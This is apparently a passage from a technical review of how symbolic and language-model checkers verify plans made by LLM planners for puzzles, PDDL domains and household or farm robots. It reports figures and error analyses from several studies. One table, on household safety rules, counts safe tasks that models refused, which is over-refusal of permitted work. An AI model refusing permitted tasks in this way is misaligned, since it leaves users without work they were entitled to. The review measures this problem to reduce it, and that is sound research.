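The loop helped every model on every task, but it left many problems unsolved. On the 200 trips with ten cities, it raised Claude's score only from 8 to 15 and GPT-4o's from 0 to 6. The comparison also favors the loop, because the critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code. The model could submit up to ten answers, and the loop would stop at the first one that this code marked correct.

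Gundawar and colleagues describe every plan that leaves the loop as guaranteed correct, but the guarantee covers only what the critics test. In Meeting Planning, the task is to see as many friends as possible, but apart from the format check, the only critic tests whether each meeting is feasible. A schedule with one feasible meeting would pass even if five were possible.

Some changes to the loop raised scores considerably. When GPT-4o mini proposed several schedules at each step instead of one, its score on Calendar Scheduling after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. Another change, tested on Travel Planner, was to delete from later prompts any options that could never work, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. This raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1% but hardly helped GPT-4o mini. The 21.1% comes from a separate run of the basic loop, which scored 23.9%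 in the table, so differences of a few points mean little. Deleting a bad option is more reliable than explaining why it is bad, because the model cannot choose it again.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Symbolic checkers would be unnecessary if language models could check plans well. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubted one plausible argument that they can. The argument is that, for many problems, recognising a correct answer takes far less computation than finding one, so a model that often fails to find a plan might still spot a bad one. They argued that the computational difficulty of a question is largely irrelevant if a model answers by retrieving something similar from its training data.

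They tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on 100 problems in each of four domains:

- *Game of 24*: combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- *Graph colouring*: colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- *Blocksworld*: rearrange stacks of blocks with a robot arm.
- *Mystery Blocksworld*: the same task with misleading names for the actions and facts, so that the model cannot rely on what it knows about blocks.

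In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 judged each of its answers in a separate query and kept revising until it approved one or reached the limit of 15 rounds. In other conditions, a sound checker judged the answers. For the two block domains, this was VAL, a standard program for validating PDDL plans. Depending on the condition, the feedback on a rejected answer stated only that it was wrong, gave the first error, or listed all the errors. In the final conditions, the researchers gave no feedback or history and asked the same question up to 15 or 25 times until the checker accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

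| Domain | One attempt | Self-critique | Checker: "wrong" | Checker: first error | Checker: all errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse in three domains and better in Blocksworld, while the sound checker improved it in all four. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one. A further Blocksworld test supports this, since taking the most common of 15 answers instead of using a checker gave 42% accuracy, almost the same as a single attempt.

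They also concluded that the content of the feedback made very little difference. That fits the results in three of the domains, where the differences between feedback levels are small enough to be chance, but not in Blocksworld, where feedback that named the first error led to 27 more solved problems than feedback that said only that the plan was wrong.

GPT-4's record as a checker explains why self-critique did so badly. The researchers compared its verdicts with the sound checker's:

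| Domain | Wrong answers it accepted | Correct answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its answers, so it discarded correct ones and went on to worse ones. Its 72.4% accuracy in judging colourings obscures this, because 382 of the 500 were wrong and rejecting all 500 would have scored 76.4%. Its explanations also cited connections that did not exist in the network, and in the Game of 24 it sometimes worked out correctly that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

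In Blocksworld it judged plans more accurately, which is presumably why self-critique helped there, but it still accepted nearly one in five bad plans. The published Blocksworld figures also contain an error, because the two rates in the table correspond to 88 mistakes in 500 judgements, while the accuracy of 71.8% beside them implies 141.

These results are dated, since GPT-4 is a 2023 model and the Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks, which current models handle easily. The experiment is still useful for separating the effects of more attempts, better feedback and a reliable stopping rule, because later studies often change all three at once.

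### Why more attempts stop helping

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, regardless of the problem and of earlier failures. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the share of problems solved within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems in one attempt. With 15 attempts the formula gives 1 − 0.6¹⁵, or 99.95%. The measured figure for 15 fresh attempts was 68%, and the other domains also fell far short:

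| Domain | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 53.7% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 92.7% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 99.95% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 45.8% | 9% |

The formula overestimates the share of problems solved because problems differ in difficulty. A score of 40% may combine some problems that are solved on most attempts with others that almost never are. The error can occur even if repeated attempts at each problem are independent. If an attempt at problem *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected share solved within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all problems. For more than one attempt, this is lower than the formula's result for the average probability, unless all the pᵢ are equal.

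An invented example comes close to the Blocksworld results. It has 60 easy problems, each with a 66% chance of being solved per attempt, and 40 hard ones, each with a 1.5% chance. One attempt per problem solves about 40 of the 100, up to 15 attempts solve 68, and up to 25 solve about 73. The first few attempts solve nearly all the easy problems, so almost all the remaining ones are hard. Solving 95% of the hard problems would take about 200 attempts at each.

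A designer therefore can't decide how many retries to allow from the one-attempt score. The score after two or three attempts is more informative because it shows how quickly the gains are shrinking. Getting past the plateau requires better odds of solving the hard problems, which might come from a better model, useful feedback or a different planning method.

### What a checker adds to a model that plans well

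LLM-Modulo was based on the premise that language models can't plan, but newer models can. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new PDDL tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were far harder than the ones GPT-4 had failed, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners tested, solved 234 with a 30-minute limit per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 20 and GPT-3.5 none.

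Replacing all the names with random strings lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only to 231. Its written reasoning indicates that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so familiarity may have helped. But in the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

Gemini still failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, almost a third. A classical planner normally returns nothing when it fails, but a language model can return a long, convincing plan with a mistake at step 180, so users need VAL to know which plans to trust.

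A checker also makes it safe to combine the two methods. Scorpion Maidu did much better than Gemini at Rovers (31 tasks to 16) and Miconic, an elevator domain (45 to 36), but much worse at Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches (23 to 44). A system that ran both and kept any plan that VAL accepted would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks, more than either alone. The language models need far more computing power, because they run on clusters of GPUs, while classical planners typically finish in seconds on one processor core when they succeed.

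Another comparison favours the language model even more. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two classical planners, OPTIC and Fast Downward, 48 problems in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, where a robot carries objects between rooms. GPT-5.2 solved all 96 in about 102 seconds each. OPTIC solved 22 in Blocksworld and 31 in Grippers, and Fast Downward solved 13 and 7. But the researchers deliberately chose problems that would strain classical planners and stopped each run after five minutes. Both domains also have simple strategies that work at any size, which suits a language model. A perfect score on 96 problems is also statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

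The same study measured how much a loop helps a weak planner and a strong one. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to plan under safety constraints, then connected it to SafePilot, a check-and-retry system. The trained model solved 95.5% of 200 test problems without the loop and 97.5% with it, using an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. The untrained model solved 1% without the loop and 25% with it, and solved none in two of the four domains. Training improved the results far more than retrying did. The loop fixed only about four of the trained model's nine failed plans, so its main contribution for that model was to stop faulty plans from reaching the robot.

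In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how models fail. They described 50 tasks in English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best configuration, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) when it wrote a complete plan. When models acted one step at a time and an impossible action ended the episode, the best score was 40%. Actions with unmet preconditions accounted for 89% of the failed complete plans, and a symbolic checker catches these errors most easily.

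The other ten tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 episodes. In a loop, such a model would keep proposing plans until the budget ran out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose older models without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions), so these scores are weak evidence about current models. Current models may be much better at recognising impossible tasks, but the good results on solvable tasks don't show whether they are.

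Recent models still plateau when the problems are hard enough. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine models on railway puzzles. The model receives a picture of a board and adds pieces of track. A simulator then moves all the cars at once, and the cars must reach the engine in the right order without colliding. After a failure, the model receives images of what went wrong and can submit another layout, up to five in total. On the 200 hardest puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% on the first attempt and 59.5% within five. GPT-6 Astra rose from 19.5% to 39.5%, and the other seven models solved at most 10%.

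Five attempts at a 30.5% success rate would solve 83.8% of the puzzles by the retry formula, so GPT-6.1 Sol also kept failing the same puzzles. It is unclear how much the feedback helped it improve, because Li and colleagues didn't test it with fresh attempts alone. They ran that comparison with a weaker model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 180 easier puzzles. Terra solved 22.8% on its first attempt. After five attempts it had solved 39.6% when shown images of its failures, 36.1% when told only that it had failed, and 36.5% when it started afresh each time. But the images used tokens, and when the researchers allowed each method the same number of tokens, fresh attempts did at least as well.

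The model used the feedback, since its first revision removed the reported fault in 175 of 417 cases, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. But 132 of those 175 revisions failed elsewhere, because moving a piece of track to help one car got in the way of another.

GPT-6.1 Terra was also much better at predicting than at planning. Given a correct layout as text, it predicted the board at four later moments without a mistake in 91.3% of cases. This is closer to the old idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one, though an 8.7% error rate would still be high for a checker.

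### Checking plans for household robots

Household tasks have shorter plans than competition problems, but the objects are more varied and success is harder to define. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built around about 250 lines of ordinary Python that test each action's preconditions. The program tracks where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. If a plan picks up a potato before opening the fridge it is in, the program stops at that action and returns the specific reason it failed, and the language model rewrites only the rest of that sub-goal. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the language model's running time.

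Bui and colleagues tested SAGE in AI2-THOR, a simulated home, with five open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their main measure was step success, the share of a plan's actions that the simulator accepts. The symbolic program has no access to this score, so the results don't just reflect the program's own checks. SAGE averaged 0.71, compared with 0.60 for a model that wrote its plan directly. SAGE had an advantage in this test because its memory contained example plans for the same tasks.

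A better test added the check to other planners. The check raised step success by 0.107 for the direct planner and by 0.016 to 0.081 for three planners with more structure, though none of these three gains was statistically significant. Across four models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold. The check therefore helps most when the planner makes many simple mistakes. On a separate benchmark, it raised the share of executable plans by about 3.6 points for the two smallest models and lowered it by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. It did not change whether the plans achieved their goals for any of these models.

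That last result was hard to see on the original tasks because every strong planner already had a perfect score on 52% of the task runs. The usual score, which Bui and colleagues call completeness, is the share of the expected objects that a plan touches. When the researchers combined two or three tasks into one, SAGE scored 0.06 to 0.23 higher than the best alternative. But a plan can touch the right object and still leave it in the wrong place. In about half of the steps in these longer plans, the named object was not among those visible to the robot, both for SAGE and for the alternative.

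The automatic tests of whether a task had succeeded were worse. One goal-checker gave the reference plans a score of 8%, although the simulator had already accepted every step of them. So Bui and colleagues used two human raters instead, who judged 72 results without knowing which planner had produced them. They rated 53% of SAGE's results as successful, compared with 40% for the direct planner and 28% for one that first split the task into sub-goals. The sub-goal planner had slightly better step success than the direct one, so a plan whose steps work may still fail to complete the task.

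While SAGE checks whether an action is possible, VIRF, the system in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), checks whether it is dangerous. VIRF has a database of formal safety rules and a program that draws logical conclusions from them. If a plan heats a metal pot in the microwave, the program can infer that the pot may spark and identify the facts behind that conclusion. VIRF sends this reasoning to the language model, which can then change the plan to move the food to another dish instead of giving up. PDDL checkers normally treat any unlisted fact as false, but VIRF treats it as unknown and, if the answer affects safety, asks the user.

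Wu and colleagues tested several versions on SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and hazardous household tasks:

| Method | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons step by step, no rules | 9.8% | 59.1% | 14.4% |
| Same model with the rules in its prompt | 1.2% | 67.0% | 22.7% |
| Checker rejects without explaining | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Checker explains each rejection (VIRF) | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |
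| Model gets the diagnosis, no repeated checks | 0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |

Both versions of the checker eliminated hazardous actions, but when the checker rejected a plan without explaining why, the model often abandoned tasks it could have done safely. Explanations cut these refusals by more than a third, and VIRF needed only 1.1 corrections on average. Most of the benefit seems to come from the explanation, since one good diagnosis (last row) was nearly as effective as the full loop and led to fewer refusals. However, only the loop tests the revised plan before the robot acts on it.

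The choice of rules was just as important. With only the rules the researchers drew from safety documents, 11.0% of plans contained a hazardous action. With only the rules they wrote by hand, 1.0% did, and with both sets, none did. These results also depend on scene descriptions that people had checked by hand. In a separate test, VIRF's own vision system described scenes with 76.3% accuracy.

Explanations helped a great deal here and in Blocksworld, but hardly at all in graph colouring or the railway puzzles. Gundawar and colleagues found a moderate benefit in Calendar Scheduling, where rejections without reasons did consistently worse than rejections with them, and giving only the first reason worked about as well as giving all of them. The most likely cause of these differences is how much a correction affects the rest of the plan. Taking a metal pot out of the microwave rarely breaks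 another step, but recolouring one point in a graph can make it clash with its neighbours. If so, explained rejections should work well for most household chores and less well for several robots that share a narrow corridor. No study has yet compared these two cases directly.

### Checking code and filling in missing facts

Some robots run code with loops and conditions, written by a language model, which a checker built for simple lists of actions can't process. NeSyRo, the system in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical constraints can all be true at once. A language model writes a specification and then the robot's code. The solver tests whether the code satisfies the specification, and the model revises the code until it does. Because the same model writes both the specification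 and the code, a translation error can go unnoticed.

NeSyRo then checks each action in turn. A planner tests whether the action is possible given the known facts, and a small language model estimates how likely the action is to work. If the combined score is too low, the robot investigates first. For example, it may check whether a drawer is locked before putting something in it. The code for this investigation goes through the same checks.

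Ahn and colleagues compared NeSyRo in simulation with Code as Policies, which runs the model's code unchecked, and with a version that adds an SMT check. When more than half of the relevant facts were missing, the average success rate over four kinds of task was 17.5% for unchecked code, 22.5% with the SMT check and 61.3% for NeSyRo. When all the facts were available, the rates were 72.5%, 78.8% and 86.3%. Formal checking alone therefore helped only slightly, and most of NeSyRo's advantage came from finding out what the robot didn't know.

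The pattern was similar on a real robot arm when facts were missing. Success rose from 10.6% to 57.5%, and the number of irreversible actions, such as dropping a fragile object, fell from 53 to 7. Some failures came from the arm's movements rather than the plan. Even with complete information, the robot succeeded in only 20% of tasks that required turning on a light, because the arm kept missing the switch.

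A language model with stronger reasoning wrote better code, but the robot still had to investigate because reasoning alone could not reveal facts such as whether a drawer was locked. On long simulated tasks with missing facts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 45% of the time with unchecked code and 75% with NeSyRo. With the much weaker GPT-4o mini, success rose from 10% to 45%.

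## When the checker itself can be wrong

A sound checker never passes a plan that breaks the specification. Many checkers are not sound because a language model does part of their work. The model may write the rule, extract the facts that the rule refers to, or give the verdict itself. Designers usually accept the model's role because nobody has written formal rules for the task, or because a requirement such as "leave the kitchen tidy" is hard to express formally. Such a checker can accept wrong plans and reject right ones even if a symbolic program performs the last step perfectly.

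### How many accepted plans are right

Suppose a planner produces a right plan with probability p. The checker accepts a wrong plan with probability a, the false acceptance rate, and rejects a right plan with probability r, the false rejection rate. Of all the plans, a share p(1 − r) are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)a are wrong and pass. The share of accepted plans that are right is therefore

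p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

The table applies this to 1,000 plans and a checker that errs 10% of the time in each direction (a = r = 0.1).

| Planner accuracy p | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 0.7 | 630 | 30 | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 360 | 60 | 85.7% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 50.0% |

The checker is the same in every row, so the share of accepted plans that are right is a poor guide to how the checker would do with another planner or with harder tasks. False acceptances also affect this share much more than false rejections do. At p = 0.4, cutting the false acceptance rate a from 10% to 1% raises the share to 98.4%, while cutting the false rejection rate r from 10% to zero raises it only to 87.0%.

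Retrying until a plan passes does not raise the share. Each attempt passes with probability s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a. Whether the first plan to pass comes on attempt one or attempt nine, it is right with probability p(1 − r)/s, which is the share above. If attempts are independent, the chance of ending with a right plan within N attempts is

[p(1 − r)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version of this formula that also covers several planners at once. More attempts make it likelier that some plan passes, but the result can never exceed p(1 − r)/s. For p = 0.4 and a = r = 0.1:

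| Attempts allowed | Ends with a right plan | Ends with a wrong plan | Ends without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 6.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 11.5% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 14.2% | 0.4% |

Both the success rate and the number of wrong plans that reach the robot more than double. A sound checker would let no wrong plans through.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how well this limit predicts real results. They tried all 144 solver-checker pairings of 12 language models and let each solver retry up to ten times. As they allowed more attempts, the measured improvement more closely followed the improvement they had calculated from a single round of checking.

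When tasks differ in difficulty, retries can lower the share of accepted plans that are right. Suppose p is 0.7 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half. After one attempt at each task, 85.7% of the accepted plans are right, as before. If the planner retries every task until a plan passes, 95.5% of the easy tasks but only 50% of the hard ones end with a right plan, or 72.7% overall. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) documents this effect in programming tasks, with unit tests as the checker. Later attempts are mostly at hard tasks, where a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests.

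The same work adds a penalty for each false acceptance and finds that, if the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. In the example with p = 0.4 throughout, six right plans pass for every wrong one. If a wrong plan does more than six times as much harm as a right plan does good, the robot should not act on accepted plans at all. The harm could easily be that large when a robot handles knives or medicines.

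Retries do help if later plans are better than earlier ones, for instance because the checker reported what was wrong. In that case p rises, which raises the share.

### Where a partly symbolic checker goes wrong

Few studies count a checker's mistakes and trace each one to its cause. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, did both for NSVIF, a checker they introduced in January 2026. It tests whether a piece of text follows written instructions and has nothing to do with robots, but it divides the work much as a robot's checker might:

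1. A language model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes a logical formula that combines them.
2. The model sorts the constraints into logical ones, such as a word count or a required keyword, and semantic ones, such as topic or tone.
3. For each logical constraint, the model writes a short Python program that tests the text. For each semantic constraint, it writes a prompt, and a language model judges the text.
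4. Z3, a widely used constraint solver, combines the results into a verdict. If the text fails, NSVIF reports which constraint it violated.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 texts, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. They compared it with three ways of having a language model judge the whole text, and with a version of NSVIF that used the model to check every constraint. All the checkers ran on GPT-4.1. Su and colleagues describe each rival as having a false acceptance or false rejection rate of "around 10%", but they calculate the rates as shares of all 820 texts, and several are well above 10%. The table instead gives false acceptances as a share of the 429 bad texts and false rejections as a share of the 391 good ones. The last column shows the formula's result at these rates for a writer that follows its instructions 40% of the time.

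| Checker | False acceptances | False rejections | Accepted texts that would be right at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges directly | 347 (80.9%) | 2 (0.5%) | 45% |
| Model with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 (9.6%) | 173 (44.2%) | 80% |
| Model debates in three roles | 117 (27.3%) | 60 (15.3%) | 67% |
| NSVIF without Python tests | 81 (18.9%) | 49 (12.5%) | 76% |
| NSVIF | 23 (5.4%) | 18 (4.6%) | 92% |

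The Python tests account for much of NSVIF's advantage. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words in a text, whereas a one-line program counts them exactly.

All 23 false acceptances happened because GPT-4.1 changed the text it was supposed to copy into the test program. The changed text met the instruction, so the program correctly accepted it. Sending the original text directly to the program should prevent these errors, so they look more like a flaw in the software than a limit of the method. In a robot, a language model that summarised camera data for the checker could cause a state error in the same way.

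The 18 false rejections had more varied causes. In 12, the model misjudged a semantic constraint. In 4, it failed to produce a working test program, so NSVIF relied on the model's own judgement, which was wrong. In one, the model added a constraint that was not in the instruction, and in another it altered the text. Z3 caused none of the 41 mistakes.

This design also needs a capable model. With the small GPT-4o mini, NSVIF had an F1 of 37.3%, compared with 66.6% when the same model judged directly. GPT-4o mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions but put at least one in the wrong category in 508. For example, it would then test whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

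### When the language model also builds the formal model

A model checker is a program that explores every behaviour a formal model allows and looks for one that breaks a formula. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write both inputs for the model checker NuSMV. Given an English description of a planning problem and a plan, GPT-5 wrote a model of the states the plan passes through and an LTL formula requiring the plan to reach the goal eventually. NuSMV then checked the model against the formula, and the researchers compared its verdict with the known answer.

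GPT-5 with NuSMV reached an F1 of 96.3%. Of the plans it accepted, 99.4% were valid, and it accepted 93.3% of the valid plans, so most of its mistakes were false rejections. GPT-5 did better when it judged the plans directly, without NuSMV, reaching an F1 of 99.65% in about a third of the time. The 96.3% also excludes the 6.87% of cases in which NuSMV could not parse GPT-5's output. If these count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV gave the right verdict in about 89% of cases, compared with 99.6% for direct judgement.

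The F1 also doesn't measure whether GPT-5's formal models were correct. It is based only on the final answer, valid or invalid, and a faulty model can still give the right answer, just as faulty PDDL could pass the PDDLCoder tests. Ramani and colleagues found several models that passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do, but didn't count them. NuSMV's proof applies to the model GPT-5 wrote, so its value depends on whether that model is correct.

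The formula can be too weak as well. *VerifyLLM*, a system for household robots that Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, describe, uses a language model to translate the task into LTL. For "heat water, add tea, serve", their example formula is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

This requires all three actions but doesn't specify their order, so a robot could satisfy it by serving an empty cup and then heating the water. The system's syntax check doesn't detect this error.

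In VerifyLLM the weak formula does little harm, because no program tests the plan against it. The system extracts the names of the facts from the formula and gives them to a language model, which examines each action alongside its neighbours and decides whether to keep, move or remove it or add a missing step. When Grigorev and colleagues removed the translation into LTL, the average number of ordering errors per plan rose only from 9.47 to 9.80, compared with 16.48 when they removed the language model's review. VerifyLLM is therefore best understood as a language model that reviews plans, despite the formal logic in its design. Its revised plans still lacked about ten of the actions in the reference plans, nearly the same number as before the review, although a plan can differ from the reference and still work.

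### Judging household actions

Language models can notice problems that no one has written a rule for. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested this on TEACh, a collection of recordings of people controlling a virtual robot to do household tasks in a simulator. The recordings contain many mistakes, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. One language model, the judge, read each sequence of actions and flagged steps that were unnecessary, contradictory or missing. Another revised the sequence, and the two repeated this up to five times. Human annotators had labelled the mistakes in 100 recordings with 1,408 actions.

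On a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini caught 80% of the mistakes, and 93% of the steps it flagged were real mistakes. A checker with hand-written rules caught only 22%. With repeated revision, the judge that caught the most mistakes found 90% of them, but one in five of its flags was wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 caught 89%, and 99% of its flags were correct.

These rates are for single actions, and a plan may contain several mistakes. If a judge catches each mistake with probability 0.9, independently, it catches all three mistakes in a plan only 73% of the time. The judges also had trouble with steps that were far apart. They missed objects that someone picked up early and used much later, and one flagged placing a second plate on a table because it looked like a repeat of the first. They saw no images, so they could not have noticed a broken plate. Many of the labelled mistakes only waste time,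 so the figures do not show how well a judge would catch dangerous actions.

Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, moved the check to after each action. A language model plans up to five actions at once and writes the expected observation after each one, such as "the robot is holding the pear". The system compares each new observation with the expected one, and if they don't match, it discards the remaining actions and makes a new plan. In text-based environments, a simple measure of similarity between the two descriptions agreed almost perfectly with human labels. In a simulated home with camera images, a vision-language model made the comparison, with many more mistakes.

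Zhu and colleagues split 300 of the image comparisons by difficulty. In the 232 easy cases, the action had failed and nothing in the scene had changed. The model judged 202 of these correctly (87%). In the 68 hard cases, something had changed, and the model had to work out whether it was the expected change. It judged 44 of these correctly (65%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 53% and 75%. The hard cases are probably more worrying, since they include actions that did something other than what was planned.

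The check still raised the average task score in the simulated home, from 56.6 when the robot carried out its batches of actions unchecked to 67.8, about the same as when the model planned every action separately. Weighted by price, the check used 29% fewer tokens than separate planning. An error in one comparison often does little damage because a later one can catch the problem. But the check cannot undo an action, and it tests only whether the robot did what it planned. If the plan has the robot pick up the pie too early, the observation matches the expectation and the robot carries on.

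### When the plan and the rule share a misreading

The checker's mistakes are often related to the planner's, especially when one language model writes both the plan and the specification from the same instruction. The error rates so far do not account for this. Suppose the model takes "fridge" to mean the freezer. The plan then puts the fish in the freezer, the specification requires at(fish, freezer), and a sound checker accepts the plan because it satisfies the specification.

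Suppose a planner misreads one instruction in ten and otherwise makes no mistakes, so p = 0.9. If a separate translator also misreads one in ten, independently, then a is at most 0.1, r is 0.1, and at least 98.8% of accepted plans are right. If the translator misreads the same instructions in the same way, a is 1 and r is 0. Every plan then passes, and 90% are right, the same share as without a checker.

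Zuzuárregui and Carpin's *As You Wish* (ICRA 2026) describes a mission planner for farm robots designed to prevent this. A farmer describes a mission in English, such as measuring a tree's temperature and then taking either a CO₂ reading or a thermal picture, depending on the result. One agent writes a mission plan from the description, and another separately writes an LTL formula. They compare only the number of tasks each has found, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin noticed that sharing more biased the agents. However, both agents run on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

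A program then generates sequences of actions that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the farmer's description. If GPT-5 rejects them, the formula agent tries again. Once GPT-5 accepts them, the model checker SPIN searches every path through the plan for one that breaks the formula. If SPIN finds one, the plan agent tries again.

The system ran 14 missions five times each and succeeded in 63 of the 70 runs. A run counted as a success if SPIN verified the plan and the plan matched what the user wanted. Six of the seven failures involved missions with loose wording, such as "low" instead of "below 30°C". GPT-5 caught at least one misreading, of a request to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean several things. The formula agent corrected its interpretation after GPT-5 rejected it.

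One of the missions that succeeded every time shows what this arrangement can miss. A farmer who had roughly estimated the length of the field asked the robot to plant 300 feet of long beans. The field measures about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to drive out of it, possibly into danger. Both agents had the field's dimensions, but the plan and the formula both followed the farmer's request, and GPT-5 checked the formula against that same request. SPIN then correctly confirmed that the plan satisfied the formula. None of the checks compared the farmer's mistaken request with the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin, who ran the missions only in simulation, conclude that such systems also need general constraints that apply to every mission.

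The rule for settling disagreements creates another risk, because once GPT-5 has approved a formula, the system treats any conflict as an error in the plan. If the formula is wrong, the plan agent may have to rewrite a correct plan until it matches the formula.

Some evidence supports using a model from another company as the judge. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine sets of questions and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Gains were largest when the checker and the solver came from different model families. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check their work while solving the problem. The questions were mostly about mathematics, logic and knowledge, but the finding is also a reason to use several different translators in a robot.

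Different models still share many mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges can then lower the share of accepted answers that are right. This happens when the vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, as it did on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

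Independent measurements can help even when a model checks its own proposals. In *RoboVerify*, Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fairly cheap model, take over from robots that had just failed at a task, for instance by dropping a block. At each step, the model proposes five actions, and ordinary code calculates distances and gripper positions from the camera and depth data. The same model then chooses one of the five in a fresh conversation. It receives the measurements but not the reasoning behind the proposals, and is told to treat any explanation as an unverified claim.

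On 120 simulated failures, the robot recovered 44.2% of the time with the full RoboVerify method, 32.5% when the model chose without the table of measurements, and 20.0% when the system picked a proposal at random. On a real two-armed robot, success in three whole tasks rose from 20.8% with a single proposal per step to 75.0%, close to the 79.2% of the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra. RoboVerify makes a good action more likely, but it always carries out one of the five proposals, even if all five are dangerous.

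## Blocking unsafe actions during planning and execution

Systems that check a robot's actions before the plan is finished differ mainly in how they handle a forbidden action. They can refuse it and ask for another, remove it from the model's options before the model writes it, or construct a permitted plan that stays close to the requested one.

### Refusing the next action

Safety Chip, the module that Yang and colleagues built around rules like the one about the pie, refuses an action and explains why:

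1. GPT-4 proposes one action, such as picking up the pie.
2. A program works out which facts the action would change and advances the automaton.
3. If the automaton can still reach an accepting state, the action stays in the plan and GPT-4 proposes the next one.
4. If it can't, the program deletes the action. GPT-4 receives the rules and the changed facts, writes a short explanation of the violation, and then proposes something else with that explanation in its prompt.
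5. When GPT-4 proposes to stop, the automaton must already be in an accepting state.

When an action is rejected, the model gets an explanation, because without new information it tends to propose a similar action again. A bad explanation can waste a turn, but it can't let a forbidden action through, because only the automaton determines which actions are allowed.

Step 5 enforces rules that require the robot to do something. In one example, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. GPT-4 tried to stop once the book was on the shelf, but the program blocked this because two of the rules required the robot to put the mail on a table and visit the television afterwards. The program blocked a second attempt to stop because the robot had passed through a hallway and therefore also had to visit a statue.

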